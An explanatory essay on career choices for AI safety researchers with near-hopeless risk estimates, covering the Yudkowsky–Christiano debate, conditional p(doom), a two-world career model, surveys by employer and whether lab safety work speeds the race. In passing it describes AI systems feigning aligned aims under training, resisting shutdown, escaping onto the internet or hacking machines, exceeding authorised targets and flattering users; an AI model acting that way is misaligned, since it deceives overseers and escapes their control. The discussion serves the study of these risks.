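# What AI safety researchers with very high risk estimates do outside the frontier labs

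## What near-hopeless researchers believe and what work is open to them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The most capable general AI models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier labs. The field's central worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Before anyone builds it, researchers hope to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend.

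AI safety researchers' risk estimates vary widely. A risk estimate, often written p(doom), is the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that even experts are often sceptical of research on such catastrophes. Among those who are worried, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A smaller, near-hopeless group gives much higher estimates, believing that catastrophe is very likely on the present course and that no known plan has a good chance of preventing it. The best known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence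 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that moved from alignment research to policy and public outreach between 2023 and 2025. Most people who share this view advise against taking a job at a frontier lab.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the same view for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, answered the list point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). One reader who later reviewed his reply judged that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's.

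### Five premises

The near-hopeless view rests on five claims: alignment is far beyond present methods, nobody can correct the first serious failure, superintelligence may come soon, AI companies will not stop on their own, and governments could stop them but have not. A person can accept some of these claims without the others.

Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is lower than his critics often suppose. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than even odds of killing more than a billion people, provided it did the job that made it worth building. He does not ask for proof or a perfect match with human values. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he denies that anyone can do it in time with existing methods.

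Yudkowsky's reasons start with how training works. Developers adjust the numbers inside a system until its outputs score well. Because the score depends on outward behaviour, a system that shares its makers' aims and one that only pretends to will score alike, so developers have no systematic way to give a system a particular goal or to check which goal it has. They also have to do this while the system is too weak to kill them, then trust its good behaviour to carry over once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky expects ability to carry over much better than good aims, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every test case and differs from the intended goal everywhere else. His one precedent is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who invented contraception. He adds that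 MIRI itself tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, a property researchers call corrigibility. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case more plainly, arguing that engineers grow an AI rather than design it, and that it may end up wanting something other than what they trained it for.

Christiano replied that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, and that society had spent very little effort on it. He argued that MIRI's failure with corrigibility was weak evidence that corrigibility cannot work, since MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He also thought animal breeding was a closer match to AI training than evolution, because developers can shape training on purpose. If someone had bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he guessed, those traits would quite likely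 hold across the present range of human behaviour. He saw no reason to expect one great leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers could keep training them as their intelligence rose. These are fairly strong objections to Yudkowsky's confidence, but they do much less to show that alignment is easy. Christiano himself thought the problem might be very hard, and that no existing plan had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration.

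Researchers also disagree about whether there will be room for iteration. Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time people run a system intelligent enough that it kills everyone if it is misaligned. His examples include a system that can get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to assemble something lethal, and one that can build a smarter successor on machines it has hacked. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed at this point with no second attempt. He and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair once it has left. Researchers can learn something from weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to stay hidden until late. For instance, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can deliberately look better behaved than it is, and he guesses that about half of the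 alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after that one.

Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. He accepted the first and rejected the second. Researchers can study deceptive behaviour in weaker systems; if they fail to solve it they are lost in any case, and if they solve it they can move on to the problems that follow. This seems right, but he also conceded a point that helps the pessimists a good deal. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, he wrote, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He concluded that having a single critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder. A pessimist who fully accepted that correction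 would have more reason to work on institutions.

The pessimists' argument requires only a fair chance that superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved, not a specific date. MIRI's edition treats it as likely that people will soon build AIs far smarter than themselves and focuses on why that is dangerous, and the book gives no year. Christiano agreed in 2022 that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. He also thought that once AI had a large impact, the world would change beyond recognition within years rather than decades, possibly within months. But he objected to Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden jump. He expected AI to get better at research gradually, and thought that by the time it could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

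That hope depends on somebody being able to tell good alignment work from bad. Christiano was fairly relaxed about this because, he argued, checking a result is much easier than producing it in nearly every branch of research and development. Yudkowsky thinks the field cannot recognise real progress even when humans make it, and he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. The question is unresolved, and events have made it urgent. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI to accelerate its own AI research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of that acceleration.

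Yudkowsky argues that if one company held back out of fear, it would achieve little. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. Even if every powerful actor held back together, he argues, this would only delay the catastrophe unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He therefore held that a careful developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal" act, one drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The book adds that people in charge of dangerous things, from leaded petrol to the Chernobyl reactor, have often played down the danger.

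Christiano thought the search for a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that a developer with aligned AI could lower the risk piece by piece by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. If he is right, a careful company does some good even while its rivals carry on. He did not claim that the companies would stop, and the record of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives little reason to expect it. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), notes that Altman signed a public statement on extinction risk and in 2023 urged senators to adopt federal licensing and external audits, then told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. But Kahn reports that in 2026 Pachocki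 called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also called for mandatory safety rules. Coming from a scientist at the head of a leading lab, this is real evidence against the bluntest form of the premise that the companies will not stop. It does not show whether a company would keep to a slowdown that its rivals refused.

Governments hardly appear in the 2022 essay, but by 2025 they had become the main hope. Yudkowsky and Soares end their book by calling for an international treaty, and take heart that the world has so far avoided nuclear war. In his reply to the essay, Christiano had already argued that Yudkowsky underrated government policy. He read Yudkowsky as thinking that a lab with overwhelming power was the most realistic way to restrict dangerous computing. He objected that ordinary policy influence, though success would be historically unusual, still looked much more likely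 to work than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied. But he also wrote that this kind of coordination has often failed, even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to defect was much smaller, and that after COVID he was less confident humanity would rise to a new challenge. His doubts are the serious objection to the current premise that governments could act, which requires action to be realistic as well as physically possible. There is still no such treaty, though Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

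Christiano accepts much of this diagnosis. In September 2026, as he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He also said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. So people can agree on much of the diagnosis and still disagree about where a worried person should work.

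### What a high estimate is conditional on

Christiano's sentence begins with "if", and so does the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Most of the numbers in public circulation carry no such condition. An unconditional risk estimate is a forecast of how things will go, all things considered. A conditional risk estimate gives the probability of catastrophe on some assumption, here that no halt takes place, where a halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more capable general AI, with no fixed end date. The rule of total probability connects them:

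P(catastrophe) = P(halt) × P(catastrophe, given a halt) + P(no halt) × P(catastrophe, given no halt)

In an invented example, two researchers both put the overall risk at 90 percent. The first thinks the risk is 90 percent whether or not a halt happens. The second thinks it is 95 percent without a halt and 20 percent with one, and gives a halt a one in fifteen chance, which also comes to 90 percent overall. The first has no reason to campaign for a halt, because success would not change the risk. For the second, every percentage point that a campaign adds to the chance of a halt lowers the risk by three quarters of a percentage point. The overall figure gives no reason to prefer one action to another, because it already includes whatever the forecaster expects other people to do. A high estimate that assumes no halt leaves open whether a halt would lower the risk. There is room for action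 only if it would and somebody can make a halt more likely.

Yudkowsky has complained about p(doom) on these grounds. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) reproduces a thread in which he asks for "action-conditional doom" and points out that people who give the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post suggests that people should at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the overall risk.

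Readers of the post raised fair objections. One said that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist at the time, so a figure that assumes present techniques could drastically overstate the danger. The same commenter objected that people use p(doom) to mean AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all future value, which can have quite different probabilities. Another asked whether the policy Yudkowsky meant was a treaty, a regulator's rule or a change of mind at the top labs. Adding a condition makes an estimate more useful only if people specify the condition, and Yudkowsky's favourite phrase, "the current pathway", leaves much unspecified.

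### Risk estimates by employer

If risk estimates depended only on the arguments, researchers with different employers should give similar ones. The best test of this is an old survey from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI and reported the answers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He approached people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people replied, about 38 percent, and none of them gave DeepMind as an employer.

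Bensinger asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent. Bensinger had expected at least 80 percent of safety researchers at the main organisations to answer more than 10 percent to the first question, but he reported that only 11 of the 19 he could count did so.

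In the discussion under the results he broke down the answers on AI that fails to do what its deployers intend.

| Employer given | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | about 21% | 26% |
| None given | about 45% | 35% |
| All other than MIRI and "none given" | about 28% | 26% |

The gap between MIRI and OpenAI is large, but it rests on very few responses. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, where 17 people received the questions. Bensinger warned that people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and that knowing who was asking may have influenced some respondents. The table also doesn't show whether MIRI attracted people who were already pessimistic or whether working there made them so. OpenAI's median of 26 percent is far from near-hopelessness, but it does count against the idea that researchers at a frontier lab thought the risk negligible.

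A slightly earlier survey gave lower figures. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. Such estimates depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and how. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger noticed another difference, which is that the form offered fourteen choices below 10 percent and two above 90. This may have nudged people towards low answers.

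Bensinger's appears to remain the only survey that gives such probabilities by named employer. Later surveys reach far more people but cover different questions. AI Impacts, which polls AI researchers in general, found that half of its respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which university and industry researchers were asked, as an open question, what worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk, with no difference between the two groups, though more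 respondents mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. These results can't be used to update Bensinger's table because respondents gave their greatest worry, not a probability.

The evidence on the labs in 2026 is mainly individual statements. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He works at a frontier lab while agreeing with near-hopeless researchers that a plan is missing.

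### The work on offer

Every kind of work below has a theory of change, the chain of steps by which its supporters expect it to produce the result they want. People who hold the near-hopelessness view can choose among:

- safety work inside a frontier lab, in spite of the usual advice;
- safety research at a university, a nonprofit or another body independent of the labs;
- technical governance, which is research on the technical questions behind AI rules, such as how to monitor chips or verify a treaty;
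- advocacy for an international halt;
- campaigns and legislation for a ban, or for a pause, meaning a temporary stop of stated length or until stated conditions are met;
- books, interviews and briefings that tell the public and policymakers about the danger;
- agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to underpin alignment;
- research on raising human intelligence, so that cleverer people could work on alignment during a long halt.

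## How a high risk estimate turns into a choice of work

A researcher cannot choose among these kinds of work from an overall risk estimate alone. They have to compare the marginal value of each, meaning how much one more person or dollar changes the probability of a good outcome. If one more campaigner for a halt makes survival slightly more likely, the campaigning is worth something even when the risk is 99 percent.

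### A model with two worlds

Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard and that nobody yet knows which. A researcher gives the easy world a credence, or subjective probability, of e, which leaves 1 − e for the hard one. In the easy world, a career in safety work at a frontier lab adds a units to the probability of survival, and a career spent on a halt adds nothing. In the hard world the lab career adds nothing, because no alignment method will be ready in time, and the halt career adds b units. A unit can be as small as one likes (for a single career it would have to be tiny), since only the ratio of a to b affects the choice. The expected gains are:

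Lab work: e × a

Halt work: (1 − e) × b

Lab work comes out ahead when e is greater than b / (a + b).

With a = 10 and b = 1, the break-even point is 1/11, or about 9 percent, so two researchers who both think alignment is probably hard can have reason to choose different work. One who gives the easy world a 20 percent chance expects 2 units from lab work and 0.8 from halt work, and should go to the lab. One who gives it a 5 percent chance expects 0.5 from lab work and 0.95 from halt work, and should work on the halt.

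Lab work may also do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research can make AI more capable, for instance because a system that learns what people want may need a better grasp of human psychology. If the lab career lowers survival probability by c units in the hard world, its expected value falls to e × a − (1 − e) × c, and the break-even point rises to (b + c) / (a + b + c). With c = 1 that is 1/6, or about 17 percent. The lab is still the better choice for the researcher at 20 percent, but by a smaller margin. For the one at 5 percent, lab work is now worse than doing nothing.

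These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured a, b or c. Changing them changes the answer a good deal.

| a (lab work, easy world) | b (halt work, hard world) | c (harm from lab work, hard world) | Break-even e | Choice at e = 20% | Choice at e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9% | lab | halt |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 17% | lab | halt |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 29% | halt | halt |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 29% | halt | halt |
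| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1% | lab | lab |

In the bottom row, someone who is 95 percent sure that alignment is hard should still join a lab, because they think a halt is almost unattainable and lab work is harmless. So the usual advice against joining a lab depends not only on pessimism about alignment, but also on some hope for a halt or a belief that lab work does real damage.

MIRI (2024) made this comparison in its *Mission and Strategy Update*. It called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but said that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to do so. This amounts to claiming that b is small and e × a is smaller. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, shared much of the diagnosis but put different values on a and b, and said on record that she disagreed with the overall choice. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She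 also expected more from influencing decision makers at the labs, and from building a scientific consensus on the risks, than from regulation in the next one to three years.

A high risk estimate also doesn't imply a low e. One researcher might give the easy world a probability of 20 percent, with a 50 percent chance that humanity survives there and no chance in the hard world. Another might give the easy world 5 percent, with an 80 percent chance of survival there and about 6 percent in the hard world, because a halt is possible. Both put the overall risk at about 90 percent, but with a = 10, b = 1 and no harm, only the first should join a lab.

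### What the model leaves out

"Easy" is a slightly misleading word here, because extra safety staff would add nothing if alignment came about by itself. *Different senses of alignment by default* sets out five positions, starting with the most optimistic. The first is that any sufficiently advanced intelligence turns out benign. The second is that market incentives are enough, and the third is that they are enough when combined with ordinary caution and existing rules. The fourth is that alignment is "tractable", meaning that it needs special effort and that such effort helps. The fifth is that alignment is "intractable", meaning that only a drastic curb on AI development is likely to prevent disaster. Lab safety work is useful mainly if alignment is tractable, so e should be the credence in that position alone. A person can therefore have a low e because they are very optimistic.

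The post puts the chance that alignment is tractable at slightly less than 50 percent. It argues that this case can still dominate the calculation, because the work available in it is more likely to succeed than a worldwide stop. This is the two-world argument with a small b. The post supports the small b by pointing to the immense problems of coordinating and enforcing a stop. Those problems are real, but the post does not estimate how much one more person could do about them. A reader with a near-hopeless outlook could accept the framework and use different numbers.

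It also warns that policies designed for intractable alignment may backfire if alignment is tractable, which the simple model leaves out. If halt work changes survival in the easy world by d units, the break-even point becomes (b + c) / (a − d + b + c). With a = 10, b = 1 and no harm from lab work, d = −2 lowers the break-even point from 9 to about 8 percent. But a halt might also help in the easy world by giving researchers time to finish solving alignment, and d = 5 raises the break-even point to 17 percent. Whether d is positive or negative is an open question, and it matters most to people whose estimates fall in the middle of the range.

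Technical research, like a halt, might help in the hard world. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* makes the same comparison, multiplying the probability of each world by the value that work could secure there, and favours technical research on the hard problem. Its author had a plan for that problem that seemed workable enough to justify continuing, and someone without such a plan would get a different answer.

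It is easy to overestimate *a*. A commenter noticed that *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* took a 10 percent chance of alignment researchers averting disaster, in the cases where safety work plausibly matters, and divided it by the number of researchers. That gives the average contribution, but a newcomer adds less than the average, since 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort reduces risk by a fixed amount. If a doubling is worth 2 percentage points, the next person to join a field of 1,000 lowers the risk by about 0.003 points, and the next to join a field of 100 lowers it by about 0.03. Work that suits the problem ten times better can therefore add no more than the alternative if ten times as many people already do it.

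The same assumption implies that a field should divide its people between labs and work on a halt. If A and B are the gains from doubling the lab and halt workforces, each in the world where it helps, the best ratio of lab staff to halt staff is e × A to (1 − e) × B. Even if everyone gave the easy world 20 percent (e = 0.2) and A were ten times B, about 71 percent of them should work in labs and 29 percent on a halt. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* gives similar advice informally, recommending that people spread their bets across possible worlds. It calls worlds where AI arrives soon, improves suddenly and is not aligned by default "pretty doomed", and notes that it is easy to focus on them. One person can't divide a career this way, but can still look for the route with too few people on it.

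### Death with dignity and the log-odds of survival

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or try very hard to. Readers wondered how much of this was a joke. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish answered that the announcement may have been a joke but most of the content was serious, since he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

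The post was partly about motivation. Yudkowsky wrote that at the odds he saw, doubling the chance of survival would only take it from 0 percent to 0 percent, and few people can work hard for that. He proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit on a base-two logarithmic scale. One bit raises a 0.1 percent chance of survival to about 0.2 percent, a 10 percent chance to about 18 percent, and a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. Ten bits would turn one chance in a thousand into roughly an even chance. Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean nobody had to die, but he told readers not to set their hearts on it.

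An advantage of this measure of progress is that it captures work that multiplies small odds, which would barely change a percentage. But it has to be applied to the overall odds. Suppose a large group of lab researchers could raise survival in the easy world from 50 to 60 percent, and an equally large group of campaigners could raise it in the hard world from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The researchers would add 0.6 bits in their world and the campaigners 3.5 in theirs. Someone who averaged those bits by credence would favour the campaign even with 80 percent on the easy world. Yet even at e = 20 percent, the lab work raises overall survival from about 10 percent to 12, while the campaign raises it to 11. Yudkowsky's definition refers to humanity's odds as a whole, so applying it correctly gives the same ranking as the two-world model.

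The scale also shows where effort raises the chance of success most. One bit adds about 17 percentage points at an even chance and less than one point at a 1 percent chance. Yudkowsky had drawn the practical lesson in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an invented conversation. Amber has invested in a company building drones that will trade goods in poor countries, and its boss has hardly thought about security. She begs Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be so valuable. Coral replies that advice wouldn't add that much. It might improve the odds from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. She says that if the project had a 15 percent chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30 or 80 percent.

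Coral would give up on this boss, and the most she can suggest is a rival project run by somebody unusually good at security. Amber protests that such a project would be very hard to arrange. Coral sees no contradiction, because the difficulty of the alternative doesn't improve the original project's chances. A pessimist can likewise argue that the difficulty of achieving a halt doesn't make lab safety work more likely to succeed. The argument helps someone choose once they know the odds, but it doesn't establish that a frontier lab is a million-to-one case rather than a 15 percent one, and people like Christiano would object on that point.

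### Working on the worlds where work matters

If effort achieves little in the worst cases, a pessimist has good reason to concentrate on cases that are better than expected. Ladish recommends something close to this, borrowing the term "outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. That player should stop trying to limit the losses, work out which cards are outs, and plan for one of them to turn up.

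Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy with a better frame of mind. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, while a good player with poor odds stays alert and keeps looking for a way to win. He added that people have to find a real way to win before they can pursue it, and that much of the work may be looking for one. He rejected betting on a particular clever scheme just because it would be nice if it worked.

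Others have used the phrase more loosely. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* describes people who "play their outs" by acting as if alignment is easy, reasoning that everyone is doomed if it is not. The post calls this taking refuge in falsehood. One reader recalled objecting to Ladish's phrase a year earlier for the same reason.

In the two-world model, the mistake in "If alignment is hard we're dead anyway" is to assume that b and c are both zero, which puts the break-even point at zero and makes lab work the better choice at any e. But whether a halt could help in the hard world, and whether lab work makes things worse there, are factual questions. Someone who gives the easy world a 5 percent chance and thinks b and c are both 1 expects to lower the chance of survival by joining a lab, a harm that is overlooked when the hard world is treated as lost.

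Yudkowsky also objects that people who act on one convenient assumption rarely stop there. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false, and the world they are planning for becomes less probable. Three independent assumptions, each 30 percent likely, have less than a 3 percent chance of all being true. If expected utility ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, a person would get to make exactly one. He also thinks such schemes take resources from more realistic work and usually do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss counterarguments.

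His arithmetic is correct if the assumptions are independent, but they aren't always. A government alarmed enough to fund alignment research might also be more willing to make labs use the results, in which case multiplying the probabilities gives too low an estimate. He also makes the stronger claim that a plan in an untested domain that looks 40 percent likely to work has no chance in real life. If that were a general rule, it would also rule out an international halt, which is another untested plan with many parts. A halt can at least draw on experience with earlier treaties, but its supporters should still expect to lower their first estimates of its chances.

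Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because the pessimists' model turns out to be partly wrong in a favourable way that nobody predicted, and because people who kept facing reality were in a position to take advantage of it. This is a good reason to maintain skills, institutions and honest communication, but it gives little help in choosing between jobs, since almost any serious work could be described as preparation for an unpredicted opportunity.

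Ladish's distinction between "comfortable improbabilities" and things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction is more useful here. If lab work and halt work both depend on nobody building superintelligence next month, the probability of that condition multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a researcher can safely plan as though it holds. A condition that only lab work needs, such as the employer acting on what its safety team finds, does not cancel out and reduces *a*. Ladish also thinks it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts will probably fail. That seems right provided the person counts the likely failure of the other parts when comparing the plan with alternatives.

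Two people who both put e at 5 percent can take the same lab job, one for sound reasons and the other for unsound ones. The first has rare skills and estimates a at 40, with b and c at 1. Lab work is then slightly better, at 1.05 units against 0.95. This person still tells friends that alignment is probably hard, and would leave if c turned out to be 2. The second starts from the claim that the hard world is lost, then assumes that the employer will use the research and that rivals will copy it. If each assumption has a 30 percent chance of holding, the 5 percent falls to less than half of one percent, and the job does more expected harm than good even with a at 40. The warning sign is that this person also ignores the hard world in later decisions, including what to publish and what to tell other people about the danger.

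Raising e because of evidence or an argument about the problem is legitimate, whereas raising it because a low e would be unbearable is self-deception. Some readers of *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* said they were not playing outs, because they thought the assumptions behind the hard problem looked increasingly false. One pointed to a method that builds human feedback into a language model's earliest training. Someone replied that the key question was how this would interact with the later training that turns such models into agents, and that nobody had direct evidence on it.

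### Whether near-hopelessness justifies giving up

One reason to do this work even if catastrophe is nearly certain, rather than enjoy the time that is left, is that a small reduction in a large risk can still be worth a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, raising the probability of survival by one in ten million saves about 800 lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later, and few ordinary careers do as much.

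That reply works only if the chance of survival is more than negligible. If humanity's survival required 75 coin tosses in a row to come up heads, even doubling the odds would save far less than one expected life, and a donor who counted only people now alive should buy mosquito nets instead. But almost nobody has grounds for such confidence, because it would require ruling out every political shock, scientific surprise and error in their own reasoning. Even the highest risk estimate in Bensinger's 2021 survey, 98 percent, leaves a 2 percent chance of avoiding the worst. At that level, a given shift in log-odds raises the chance by about a thirteenth as much as it would at even odds, which is small but not negligible.

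The pessimists may also be wrong about how hard alignment is. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and thought this was far too few to show that the problem was out of reach. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it, and warned that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" could discourage the people most likely to find something new. Examples like this come from fields where somebody eventually succeeded, so they show that sudden progress is possible but not that it is likely. Yudkowsky counters that surprises hurt more often than they help, and that a rocket whose designers have misunderstood something fundamental tends to explode rather than fly further. Even if he is right, a modest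 chance of a helpful surprise is enough to refute the claim that nothing is worth trying.

MIRI says that it did not foresee how receptive the public and policymakers would be in 2023, and that the situation looked a little less bleak afterwards. It has also said that it would be a mistake either to give up or to start piling on optimistic assumptions.

The arithmetic doesn't solve the problem of motivation. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three options for someone who can't work hard at a goal that looks unreachable. They can change their psychology, which the post describes as ideal but historically very hard. They can persuade themselves that something they do will make survival likely, which the post calls hope. Or they can change the goal from survival to improving the log-odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposes. Ladish's kind of hope doesn't quite fit the list, because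 he keeps the goal of winning and says he can do so while facing the grim probabilities. Which approach works probably varies from person to person, and Ladish tells readers who find Yudkowsky's framing helpful to keep using it.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dignity meant accepting death quietly, because that would not improve the odds of survival. He opposed desperate measures almost as firmly, and Ladish agreed that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. But Yudkowsky conceded some of the objection, saying he had fought hardest when he thought survival was roughly an even chance, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. That is consistent with his own curve. As the return on effort falls, people have more reason to spend time on health, family and other good causes, so a near-hopeless researcher can reasonably refuse to sacrifice everything and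 still keep working.

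## What pessimists expect their labour to do inside a frontier lab

People who warn against joining a frontier lab usually make some mix of four claims: that safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up the race, that safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible, that the research labs reward misses the hardest problems, and that an employee cannot stop a launch. If the claims about speed and reputation are right, lab work does harm (c in the two-world model). If labs reward the wrong research or ignore what their researchers find, the benefit (a) shrinks. The evidence for each claim is different, and a person can believe one without the rest.

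### Whether safety research speeds up the race

The usual example of safety work that may also speed up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. RLHF has helped developers control their models. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Systems that do what people want are more useful, so more people adopt them and build on them.

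Companies now openly use alignment to sell their models. On its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and invites customers to delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they make it hard to deny that the same work can both improve safety and help sell a model.

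*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* applies the same worry to AI research assistants. If OpenAI trains a model to help its alignment team, the rest of the company can use that model to build AGI faster. The post predicts that such an assistant would help capability research more than alignment research, because an unaligned AGI is probably much easier to build than an aligned one. According to the post, the assistant could still do more good than harm, depending on which parts of alignment turn out to be hard. OpenAI now uses AI to accelerate its own research.

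80,000 Hours replies mainly that one more researcher does little to speed up the field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance even when it also advances AI, though it calls the question very controversial. It quotes an anonymous adviser who said that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only a six-thousandth to the effort. That figure is right only if all researchers contribute equally, and whoever invents the next RLHF will have a much larger effect. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse harmful work. It also notes that if chips keep accumulating while other progress slows, later advances could come faster and leave less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

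In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension captured about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100 percent would mean one was the reverse of the other.

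| Safety property tested | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
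| Lacking knowledge useful for biological attacks | WMDP | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test that correlates with capability more strongly than that is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The biological knowledge test correlates negatively with capability almost by definition, because a model loses points for knowing things. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the scoring doesn't force more capable models to flatter their users.

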